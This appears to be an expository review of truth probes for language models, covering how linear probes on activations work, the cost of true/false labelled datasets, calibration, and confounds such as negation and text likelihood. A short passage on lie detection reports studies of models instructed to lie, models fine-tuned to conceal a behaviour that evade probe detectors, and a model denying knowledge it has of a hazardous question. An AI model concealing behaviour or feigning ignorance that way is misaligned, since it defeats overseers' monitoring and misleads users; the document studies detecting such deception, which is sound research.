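# Truth-labelled datasets and the measurement of uncertainty in language models

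## What is a truth probe, and what would it mean to read a model's uncertainty?

A truth probe is a small statistical classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and returns a score for whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. To build one, researchers collect sentences that people or a database have marked true or false (a truth-labelled dataset), run them through the model, and fit the classifier to reproduce the labels, leaving the model unchanged. Researchers hope that a model trained on a large share of written text carries some internal trace of whether a sentence is true, and that a probe can detect it even when the model's output is wrong or dishonest.

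The score lies between 0 and 1, like a probability. Whether a score of 0.6 means that the model is 60% sure depends on what the score measures, and there are several possibilities.

### From a sentence to activations

A language model predicts how a text continues. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then swaps each number for a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a long stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" might begin with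 features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. A model with 40 layers produces 400 activations for a ten-token sentence, and a researcher has to choose which to read.

Researchers usually probe the vector of the last token, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", where only the vector for "in" can contain information from all four words. The model also predicts the next token from the last token's final vector alone, so any information that affects the prediction must reach that vector.

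This has some experimental support. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave the open model LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and a request to call the statement true or false. They then replaced single activations with ones saved from a run where the prompt had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how far each swap moved the model towards "TRUE". Swaps had an effect at the city's name and at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They also had an effect at the statement's last word and its full stop, which suggested to them that the model stores a summary of the whole statement there, including its truth. They mostly used activations from the full stop, because those at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself, so that sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were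 true.

Reading the last token is a convention that not everyone accepts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that it relies on the model to carry the signal to the end of the sentence. They prefer to probe where the statement first becomes true or false, for instance at "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares several options and chooses the average over all tokens. The probe's arithmetic is the same in each case.

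### The probe itself

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image-recognition networks. They compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once without influencing the network. The standard version for truth is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The bias b is a single number that shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, totals of −2, 0 and 2 become 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. The output p is the probe's score.

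Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a direction. The score depends only on how far along this direction h lies, so two sentences can have activations that differ in every other respect and still get the same score.

Training means choosing w and b. Each statement has a label y, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the cross-entropy loss for that statement is

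−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a true statement, the loss is 0.11 at a score of 0.9, 0.69 at a score of 0.5, and 2.30 at a score of 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. A standard optimisation program adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training statements, and researchers then test the probe on statements they held back. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing, with 1,000 training steps. It also centres the activations on their mean and then omits b.

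The labels alone determine what the probe is trained to detect, since nothing in the formula concerns truth. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fits the same equation to grammaticality labels and gets a grammaticality probe. A probe receives only h, not the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

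The mean-difference probe is simpler. It sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones, without any optimisation. Marks and Tegmark found that in larger models it generalised about as well as the trained probe, and that shifting activations along its direction changed the model's true-or-false outputs more than shifting them along the trained probe's direction in seven of eight comparisons.

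### Four things one number might mean

Take the sentence "The library in Millbrook opens on Sundays", and suppose that three in ten libraries in towns like Millbrook do. On that evidence the chance that the statement is true is 0.3. (Strictly, the library either opens or it doesn't. The 0.3 describes what someone with only this evidence should expect.)

The model's credence is its own degree of belief in the statement, if it has one. Perhaps its training data contained more about libraries in big cities, and its credence is 0.4.

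A model with a credence of 0.4 that the library opens on Sundays would answer "no" when asked whether it does. That answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, because seven in ten such libraries stay closed on Sundays.

Finally, the probe assigns its classification a confidence, which might be 0.95 because something about the wording puts the activation far along w.

So four numbers, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95, attach to one sentence, and each is a sensible answer to a different question. The number a probe tends towards depends on its labels. If the labels mark whether statements are true, it tends towards 0.3. Other researchers label whether the model's answers are right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on a model that forecasts world events. The probes read the model's activations as it reasons and predict whether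 its forecast will turn out correct. On the library question, a good probe of this kind would return 0.7. Neither kind of label records the model's credence.

The quantities seem to differ in real models too. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews earlier findings that a model can encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. It also reports Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction along which a linear probe predicts a model's accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind the confidence the model expresses in words. A shift along one direction therefore barely changes the reading along the other.

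Credence is the hardest of the four to define or measure. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They also distinguish measuring a credence from eliciting useful probabilities, since a model could produce excellent probabilities by imitating a careful person. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) define credence as the probability a model would assign if a single consistent probability distribution described its beliefs. They use this as a reference point without assuming that any actual model fits it. On their account, asking a model how sure it is and counting how often its repeated answers agree are both ways to estimate this hidden probability, and either may be inaccurate.

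A probe is another candidate estimator of a model's credence, but it is trained to match labels, regardless of that credence. Scores in the middle of the range are especially hard to interpret. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot distinguish true from false for that statement.

### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are calibrated when they match how often the claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims scored 0.7 are true. They discriminate well when true claims tend to score higher than false ones, whatever the actual numbers. Suppose three probes score the same ten statements, five true and five false.

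| Probe | Scores on the five true statements | Scores on the five false statements | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 each | 0.90 each | 0.455 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 four times, 0.2 once | 0.8 once, 0.2 four times | 0 | 0.8 |

The calibration error here is the gap between a score and the share of true statements among those that received it, averaged over all the statements. Probe B is off by 0.01 on half the statements and by 0.90 on the other half, so its calibration error is 0.455. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Of the 25 true-false pairs, probe C ranks 16 correctly, ties on eight and ranks one incorrectly, so its AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80.

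Probe A is perfectly calibrated but useless, and no rescaling will help it. Matta and colleagues stress that a probe can be both. Probe B looks terrible but is easy to repair, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Someone who knows the right answers can make B perfect by mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0.

Calibration also depends on the set of questions. If probe A is given ten statements and nine are true, its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.4, although the probe has not changed. A probe that is calibrated on geography may be poorly calibrated on medicine, and checking this requires labelled medical statements.

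Some methods can be much better than others at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Matta and colleagues asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,500 short factual questions. Two methods that query the model about an answer it has already given reached AUROCs of 0.559 and 0.596, only a little better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Counting agreement among 16 sampled answers reached 0.825.

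If a model is overconfident, an accurate report of its credences will be overconfident too. A better calibrated probe is therefore not necessarily a more accurate measure of the model's credences. In the library example, the calibrated forecast is 0.3, but an accurate reading of the model's credence would be 0.4.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from chance or ambiguity in the matter itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin flip, where no further information would justify a forecast other than 50%. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. For example, someone unsure about the Millbrook library can find the answer by reading the sign on the door.

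A single score does not distinguish epistemic uncertainty from uncertainty about chance events. A model could have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads and a credence of 0.5 that the library opens on Sundays, but looking something up would help only with the library. For most uses of a probe, epistemic uncertainty matters more because it marks the gaps in what the model knows.

### Why anyone wants such readings

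The most immediate use of a truth probe is to catch false output, since language models often state falsehoods in the same confident tone as facts. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on a model's activations to estimate the probability that a statement is truthful, whether they supplied the statement or the model wrote it. A trustworthy reading of the model's uncertainty would also show which answers need checking before anyone relies on them.

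Detecting lies is a different task. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model that mistakenly repeats a popular error has not lied, so a lie detector has to track the model's belief as well as the truth of the sentence. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examines a case where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although tests have shown that it does know.

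Current detectors do not meet the demand. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities. The detectors' median balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) was 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models fine-tuned to conceal a behaviour. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably.

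The most ambitious use of a truth probe is to find out what a model represents as true when people do not know the answer, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate it with an AI weather reporter. Its developers have records of temperature, rainfall and wind, so they can correct its answers about those. The system may also be able to infer whether the sun shone, but the developers have no record of sunshine and cannot check its answers about it. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct. This is a reason to look inside the model, though it does not show that a probe would succeed.

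Herrmann and Levinstein list claims on which people would like to know what a model thinks, such as that most people won't benefit from multivitamins and that string theory is the right framework for quantum gravity. Nobody can label these claims with confidence, and a sensible model would probably be unsure about many of them. The statements available for training a truth probe are settled, and each is labelled 1 or 0, with no values in between. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, argue that a probe can learn to recognise a model's uncertainty only if some of its training examples make the model uncertain. It is therefore unclear whether truth labels can teach a probe to read uncertainty.

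## What does it cost to write and label true and false statements?

A labelled statement can cost anywhere from a fraction of a cent to about $200. Most datasets for truth probes are at the cheap end because their makers put facts from existing tables into sentence templates. This works only for facts that have been tabulated, and a large language model was probably trained on many of those. Statements that a strong model would be uncertain about usually have to come from experts, and even experts don't know whether some of the most interesting ones are true.

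### Filling templates from tables

Azaria and Mitchell published a dataset of 6,084 statements in 2023, and researchers still reuse parts of it. They began by choosing topics with a reliable table: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. To write a true statement about an element, they joined its name to one of its properties ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"). To write a false one, they took the same property from another row, chosen at random ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"), and drew again if the two values matched. Nobody has to judge individual sentences, because the label depends only on which row the value came from.

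For a sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and the researchers removed 48 facts that at least one checker questioned. That left 612 statements, compared with 5,472 from the tables.

Template sentences are uniform and sometimes odd, such as the true sentence "The llama has a diet of herbivore". Random swapping does not control how easy the false ones are to reject, and this varies a lot. It takes some chemistry to know that indium is not in the lanthanide group, but little knowledge to reject a sentence that describes the whale as having large ears and being good at digging up termites.

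Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a similar method with more checks. Their city statements come from the GeoNames database and cover the 700 most populous cities plus 700 drawn at random from the other cities with at least 30,000 people. For the medical set, they ran two disease-recognition programs over the drug descriptions in DrugBank and kept only the terms that both marked. They made false statements by pairing a drug with a disease whose name shared no words with those listed for that drug. All three sets also contain negated statements, such as "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia".

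| Dataset | Source | True | False | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | GeoNames | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | 7,252 |
| Medical indications | DrugBank | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | 6,903 |
| Word definitions | WordsAPI | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | 8,500 |

A "neither" statement concerns something invented, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so the model should have no grounds to call it true or false. To invent the names, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a program that learns which groups of letters tend to follow each other in real names and uses those patterns to generate new ones. Of 500 generated city names, 310 were absent from GeoNames, and only 219 of those remained after a web search ruled out names spelled almost the same as those of real cities.

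The largest truth set of this kind has 1,151,844 statements, built from 37 hand-written templates. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, drew its facts from Wikidata5M, a big collection of subject-relation-object triples. They note that a swapped answer is certain to be false only if the question has a single right answer, so they chose relations that are nearly one-to-one, such as place of birth. Some statements labelled false may still be true, because the relations also include the languages a person speaks, which can have several right answers. Facts can also go out of date. Wu and Wei print "Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to Russell Edward Brand" as a true test statement, but Hudson, the singer Katy Perry, and Brand divorced in 2012. The medical set could also have true statements labelled false, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept only the first sentence of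 each drug's description, leaving out any diseases mentioned later.

The wording can also reveal the answer. Someone who knows nothing about Genichi Kawakami can still guess that his given name is Gen'ichi rather than Angelo. A classifier working from single statements reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the given-name relation. Wu and Wei kept that relation in the test set, but they dropped facts whose subject and answer share a word. They also sampled subjects across all levels of fame, because famous subjects, which the model has probably seen, would otherwise fill the dataset.

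The last step is to balance true and false statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) turns multiple-choice questions into statements, which is an easy way to cover academic subjects from anatomy to astronomy. But each question has one right option and three wrong ones, so the sample has 895 true statements and 2,685 false ones. This imbalance can distort measurements of uncertainty. If a statement's activation carries no information about truth, a probe minimises its loss by returning the share of true statements in its training data. A probe trained on this set without correction would tend to give such a statement 0.25 instead of 0.5, only because the original questions had three wrong options for each right one. Researchers can avoid this by discarding some of the false statements or giving the true ones more weight.

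Negating statements is another way to balance a set, and it takes almost no work. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) describes how Bürger and colleagues inserted "not" into every statement in six datasets, which made the true statements false and the false ones true.

### Experts and language models as labellers

Statements that don't come from tables need someone to write them and someone who knows whether they are true. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, employed 39 legal experts, who spent about three hours on each item at a labour cost of over 100 yuan (roughly $14). For *CiteEval* (2025), which concerns whether citations support an answer, contracted annotators went through each item three times without seeing earlier verdicts. That cost $31.50 an item, or $37,800 for 1,200 items. Having experts correct model-written items is cheaper. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean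 legal questions, paid each expert about $75 to revise 20 such items and evaluate 60 more, which is less than a dollar per item.

Simple judgements cost much less. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the cost of three crowdworkers' verdicts on one example at £0.41 and that of a self-hosted language model's verdict at no more than $0.0025. Model labels are not always that cheap, since a verdict from GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about $0.36.

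Models can write the statements too. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Gemini-3-Pro wrote pairs of true and false claims of four kinds, including fictional truths such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". After the researchers removed poor or ambiguous claims by hand, about 1,200 of each kind remained. *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that makes roughly 6,000 questions about images for around $30. Similar datasets made by hand have cost thousands of dollars or more. Manual checks found 96% of the pipeline's answers correct.

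The remaining 4% would affect a probe's scores. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong at random, and that a statement with certain activations is true with probability q. The score that minimises the loss is then

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

With e = 0.04, the best score for a statement that is certainly true is 0.96. The missing 0.04 comes from the labelling, though it looks like slight uncertainty in the model.

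Language models' labelling errors are often not random. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sorted wrong medical answers by type of failure. It agreed with the study's labels 88% of the time for one type and 44% for another. The researchers then flipped 37% of those labels at random, and a classifier's accuracy fell only from 66.3% to 60.7%. That result is reassuring about random errors, but less so about a labeller whose errors nearly all go the same way, because a classifier can learn a consistent mistake.

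*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, compares 25,000 labels from a GPT model, costing $29, with a human-labelled set costing $316. Classifiers trained on the GPT labels did better with three of the four base language models tested, but a larger share of their errors were made with high confidence. Confidence was above 0.9 for 2–14% of errors with human labels, 11–30% with the GPT model's labels, and 21–39% with a Qwen model's labels. Anyone who sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss more of the mistakes. Truth probes may behave differently, but this is a reason not to judge cheap labels by accuracy alone.

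### Why the price rises as models improve

A probe for uncertainty needs training questions that make the model unsure. Almost any quiz will do for a weak model, but a strong one needs questions that are hard for experts, and the writers may have to discard much of what they produce. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test of understanding AI papers, checked each new question against three models. If any of them answered correctly, the writer had to make the question harder. Using better models for this check means more rewriting per accepted question. The dataset cost about 50,000 yuan in total.

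Hager and colleagues cite a cost of around $120,000 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Its makers paid nearly $100 an hour, or about $200 a question, for roughly two hours of work that included half an hour of writing, two checks by other experts, and three attempts by skilled people from other fields. The experts who checked the questions agreed with the writer's answer on only about 74% of those first collected, even after allowing for mistakes the checkers admitted. The makers then selected a stricter subset.

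Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, reports that it involved over 1,000 experts and $500,000 in prizes, so the prizes alone came to about $200 a question. He also reports that researchers at FutureHouse, a company that builds literature-search agents, judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. The exam's makers put expert disagreement on a health-focused subset at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. By either estimate, labels for hard questions are less reliable than labels for easier ones, as well as more expensive.

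Easy benchmarks contain errors too, and these matter more as models improve. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, are invalid, according to *Fantastic Bugs* (2025). Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the answer key is wrong on 50 of those 990. Grading against the key would then count 60 answers as wrong, 50 of which are right. A probe trained on these grades to predict the model's mistakes would learn mostly from errors in the key.

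Hard questions don't stay hard for long, either. Hager and colleagues note that the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release. Published questions may also enter the training data of later models, and outsiders usually can't check this because developers seldom disclose what they trained on. A model will be confident about an item it has memorised, but that confidence is little evidence of how it handles new questions of the same difficulty. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote new datasets partly to reduce this risk. New sentences protect against memorised test items but not against familiar facts, such as the location of a large city, which appears all over the web.

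One thing pushes the other way, which is that larger models need fewer labels. Wu and Wei trained probes on models of different sizes with between 32 and a million labels, and measured error as 1 − AUROC. For their more elaborate probe, which reads every layer and token, the error roughly follows

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀/(D + D₀)

Here D is the number of labels, and the floor is the error that remains however many labels there are. D₀ is the number of labels at which the probe's error is halfway between chance (0.5) and the floor. It was about 8,200 for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 240 for one with 72 billion. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.54 for the small model and 0.86 for the large one.

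So the price per label rises while the number needed falls, and the total cost could rise or fall. However, these curves are for labels taken from a table, and they measure only how well the probe ranks statements, so 240 is not an estimate of the number of labels needed for calibrated scores on hard questions.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Researchers with a fixed budget must balance the quality of their labels against the quantity. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this tradeoff on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. They used correct labels as the good ones and took cheap, less accurate labels from a small model. They then fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones, in varying proportions. They assumed prices of $1 for a good label and $0.10 for a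 cheap one, but they have in mind problems where a good label costs far more.

| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

The paper describes three regimes. When the budget is very small, the model learns more from ten cheap, rough labels than from one good label. In the middle, the model has learnt most of what it can from cheap labels, so the next dollar is better spent on a good one. In this mixed regime, using both kinds beats using either alone. Once the budget covers enough good labels to train the model almost fully, cheap ones add nothing. The budgets that separate the regimes depend on the tasks. On average across five tasks, buying only good labels was already the best choice at $1,024.

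Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels on the examples where the model's predictions were least certain after the first stage. At $257, this gave 79% instead of 77%, a difference within the margin of error.

It is unclear how far any of this carries over to probes. Mallen and Belrose changed the model itself, whereas a probe leaves it alone, and they scored accuracy rather than calibration. Given the overconfident errors in the hate-speech study, the best mixture for reading uncertainty may well contain more good labels than the table suggests. (Whether to train on easy or hard questions is a separate choice.)

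### Sentences that nobody can label

No budget is large enough to label some sentences true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein want to test belief readings on claims where researchers know the answer and can be confident that the model should know it too. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one would start with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. Their standard rules out "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "humans have free will". A researcher could poll economists or philosophers about these claims, but the resulting labels would record what the profession thinks.

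Their examples about the future include a global recession caused by climate change by 2050. The main obstacle to labelling such a statement is time. Even in 2051, economists might agree that a recession had happened but still argue about its cause, and by then the answer would be little use to anyone who had wanted a forecast. Statements about unsettled science can't be labelled until the research is done. A large enough trial might settle whether most people benefit from multivitamins, though it would cost far more than any annotation budget, but nobody knows what it would take to settle whether string theory is correct.

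A few unlabelled sentences are easier to handle than those about free will or Keynesian economics, because we can say what a sensible credence would be. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a sensible credence is clearly close to 0.5. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that sentences like this could serve as a kind of calibration test.

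## Which properties do truth labels fail to separate from truth?

After researchers exclude the sentences nobody can label, the true statements that remain are also ones that most people believe, that anyone can look up, and that appear in textbooks. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, an early critique of truth probes, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued that a probe could learn one of these other properties and still match the labels.

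A probe that had learnt to detect popularity instead of truth would distort measurements of uncertainty. If a claim were popular but the model's credence in it were only 0.5, the probe would return a score near 1.

### The argument

Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two conditions on training statements, that the model should know the answer and that researchers should be sure of it, and think the second is harder to meet. It excludes opinions ("Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time"), loose descriptions ("France is hexagonal") and claims about motives, such as that Caesar invaded Gaul out of ambition.

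Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that when two properties agree on every training example, the labels cannot show which one the probe detects. Testing on held-out statements doesn't help if those statements were selected the same way. The two properties may differ only on claims that nobody could label, which are the claims people most want to use the probe on.

Image classifiers have a similar problem. If every training photo of a cow shows grass and every photo of a camel shows sand, a classifier may learn to recognise the ground and call a cow on a beach a camel. The remedy is to add photos of cows on sand. For truth, the equivalent would be statements that are true but not widely believed, or printed in textbooks but false. Some are easy to find, but others are impossible to label correctly.

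| Statement | True | Commonly believed | Easy to confirm | In textbooks | Label it would probably get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is a city in Libya | yes | yes | yes | yes | true |
| Humans have exactly five senses | no | yes | no | in some | depends on the labeller |
| The library in Millbrook opens on Sundays (supposing it does) | yes | no | no | no | none, unless someone visits |
| Light waves travel through an aether (labelled in 1882) | no | yes | no | yes | true |
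| The continents move (labelled in 1920) | yes | no | no | no | false |

Most training statements resemble the first row. A version of the second appears in Azaria and Mitchell's set of scientific facts, although people also have a sense of balance, among others. The last two rows are difficult because a careful labeller of the time would have got both wrong and had no way of knowing. Today's experts are presumably wrong about some things too, but nobody can identify those errors and correct the labels. If a dataset contains errors of this kind, a probe that detects "printed in textbooks" will match its labels better than a probe that detects truth.

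Labels can separate truth from some other properties. Including popular misconceptions in a dataset separates truth from common belief, because experts can say that the public is wrong. Separating truth from what experts accept is much harder, since the labels record what experts accept. Levinstein and Herrmann think that better datasets will rule out some of the alternatives to truth, but that ruling out all of them would require statements with unreliable labels.

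For statements the model knows, truth labels also fail to separate truth from what the model believes, which is what someone measuring its credences wants to find. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his beliefs. Similarly, a probe could turn information in a model's activations into good probabilities that the model itself never uses.

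### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their worry on LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model that Meta released in 2023. They copied the design of Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear probes. The probes read the activation at each statement's last word in three of the last nine layers. Levinstein and Herrmann trained each probe on all topics but one and tested it on the topic left out. For each topic and layer, they kept the best of ten probes.

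They then wrote negated versions of the statements about science and companies, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges below cover the three layers.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
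| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Scores well below 50% mean that the probes tended to classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The last column shows a second attempt with much more relevant training data. Before the test on negated facts, for example, those probes had trained on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies. They had therefore seen the right label for "The earth orbits the sun" and many sentences containing "not", but they still did only slightly better than guessing.

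The researchers concluded that the original probes had probably learnt a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements. They expected that training on more negations would produce better probes. But those probes could still rely on a feature that only correlates with truth, and so fail on some other kind of sentence.

Marks and Tegmark suggest what such a feature might be: close association. Beijing and China are closely associated, so a sentence that links them is usually true, unless it contains "not". Suppose that activations have one direction for truth and another, perpendicular to it, for association. Let T be the average distance between true and false statements along the truth direction, and A the distance along the association direction. In plain statements, the true ones are higher on both. In negated statements, the true ones are higher on truth but lower on association.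 The cosine of the angle between the two true-minus-false differences is then

(T² − A²) / (T² + A²)

The cosine is 1 when the differences point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. If association is three times as strong as truth, the cosine is −0.8, and a mean-difference probe trained on plain statements will tend to misclassify negated ones. If the two are equally strong, the cosine is 0 and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If truth is three times as strong, the cosine is 0.8 and the probe classifies most of them correctly.

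All three cases seem to occur within a single model. Marks and Tegmark compared the direction that separates true from false statements about cities with the direction that does so for the negated statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, they found that the two directions are opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later layers, and similar in still later ones. A probe's success on negated statements can therefore depend on the layer.

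The formula also suggests a remedy, since adding the two differences cancels the association part and leaves only truth. Marks and Tegmark indeed found that probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In *Truth is universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler built a classifier to deal with the negation failure, and it told simple true and false statements apart with 94% accuracy.

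### Likely text

Because language models learn by predicting text, a probe might also detect whether a sentence is likely. Such a probe would classify plain statements very well. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is 0.85 for Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish words. For the negated versions it is −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, and completing the sentence with it gives a likely but false statement.

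To test this possibility directly, they made a dataset of 10,000 text fragments that make no factual claims. Each ended in either the token a model ranked most likely or the one it ranked hundredth. Probes trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending were good at identifying true statements in the Spanish vocabulary dataset, where the likely statements are nearly the same as the true ones. On some other datasets, especially those where likely statements tend to be false, the probes did worse than chance. This is good evidence that the models represent something about truth beyond how likely the text is.

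Truth and likelihood are also hard to tell apart by changing the model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false Spanish statements along various directions and measured how far its answers moved towards those for true statements, with 1 meaning all the way. The mean-difference direction from the city statements scored 0.77, and the one from likely text scored 0.70. The high correlation between truth and likelihood in the Spanish set may explain this result, but the result still shows that a direction can strongly affect true-or-false answers without being a truth direction.

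The control also does not separate truth from the other properties in the table. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

### More varied training data

Another response is to train probes on so many kinds of data that no accidental cue works on all of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, from trivia questions to summarising news. They trained probes on up to 14 of the tasks and tested them on the other three.

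A probe trained on LLaMA-2-7B-chat using only TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, was 82% accurate on new questions from the same set. It was only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. So training data that separate truth from common belief do not guarantee a probe that works elsewhere. Training on a wide collection of datasets raised accuracy on the same eight to about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model whether each answer was correct. With Mistral-7B, the best probe reached 77%.

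The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Some of the remaining errors may not come from the probe, because the model probably didn't know the answers to some questions.

However, variety only weakens cues that differ between datasets, and all of these datasets have answer keys, so they contain only questions that somebody could answer. The collection may also have introduced a new cue. Where a dataset had no wrong answers, Liu and colleagues mostly asked GPT models to write convincing ones, while the right answers came from the dataset. In many of the datasets, being false would then coincide with being written by a language model, and a probe might use that cue.

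### Is the fault in the probe or the model?

A probe can find a general truth direction only if the model has one. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that probes fail on negations because some models represent truth inconsistently. They trained four simple kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements, using eight models of increasing ability.

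| Model | Topics (of six) on which the probes carried over to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-chat upwards, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well, which supports the view that the model matters more than the probe. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes alone were not creating the signal.

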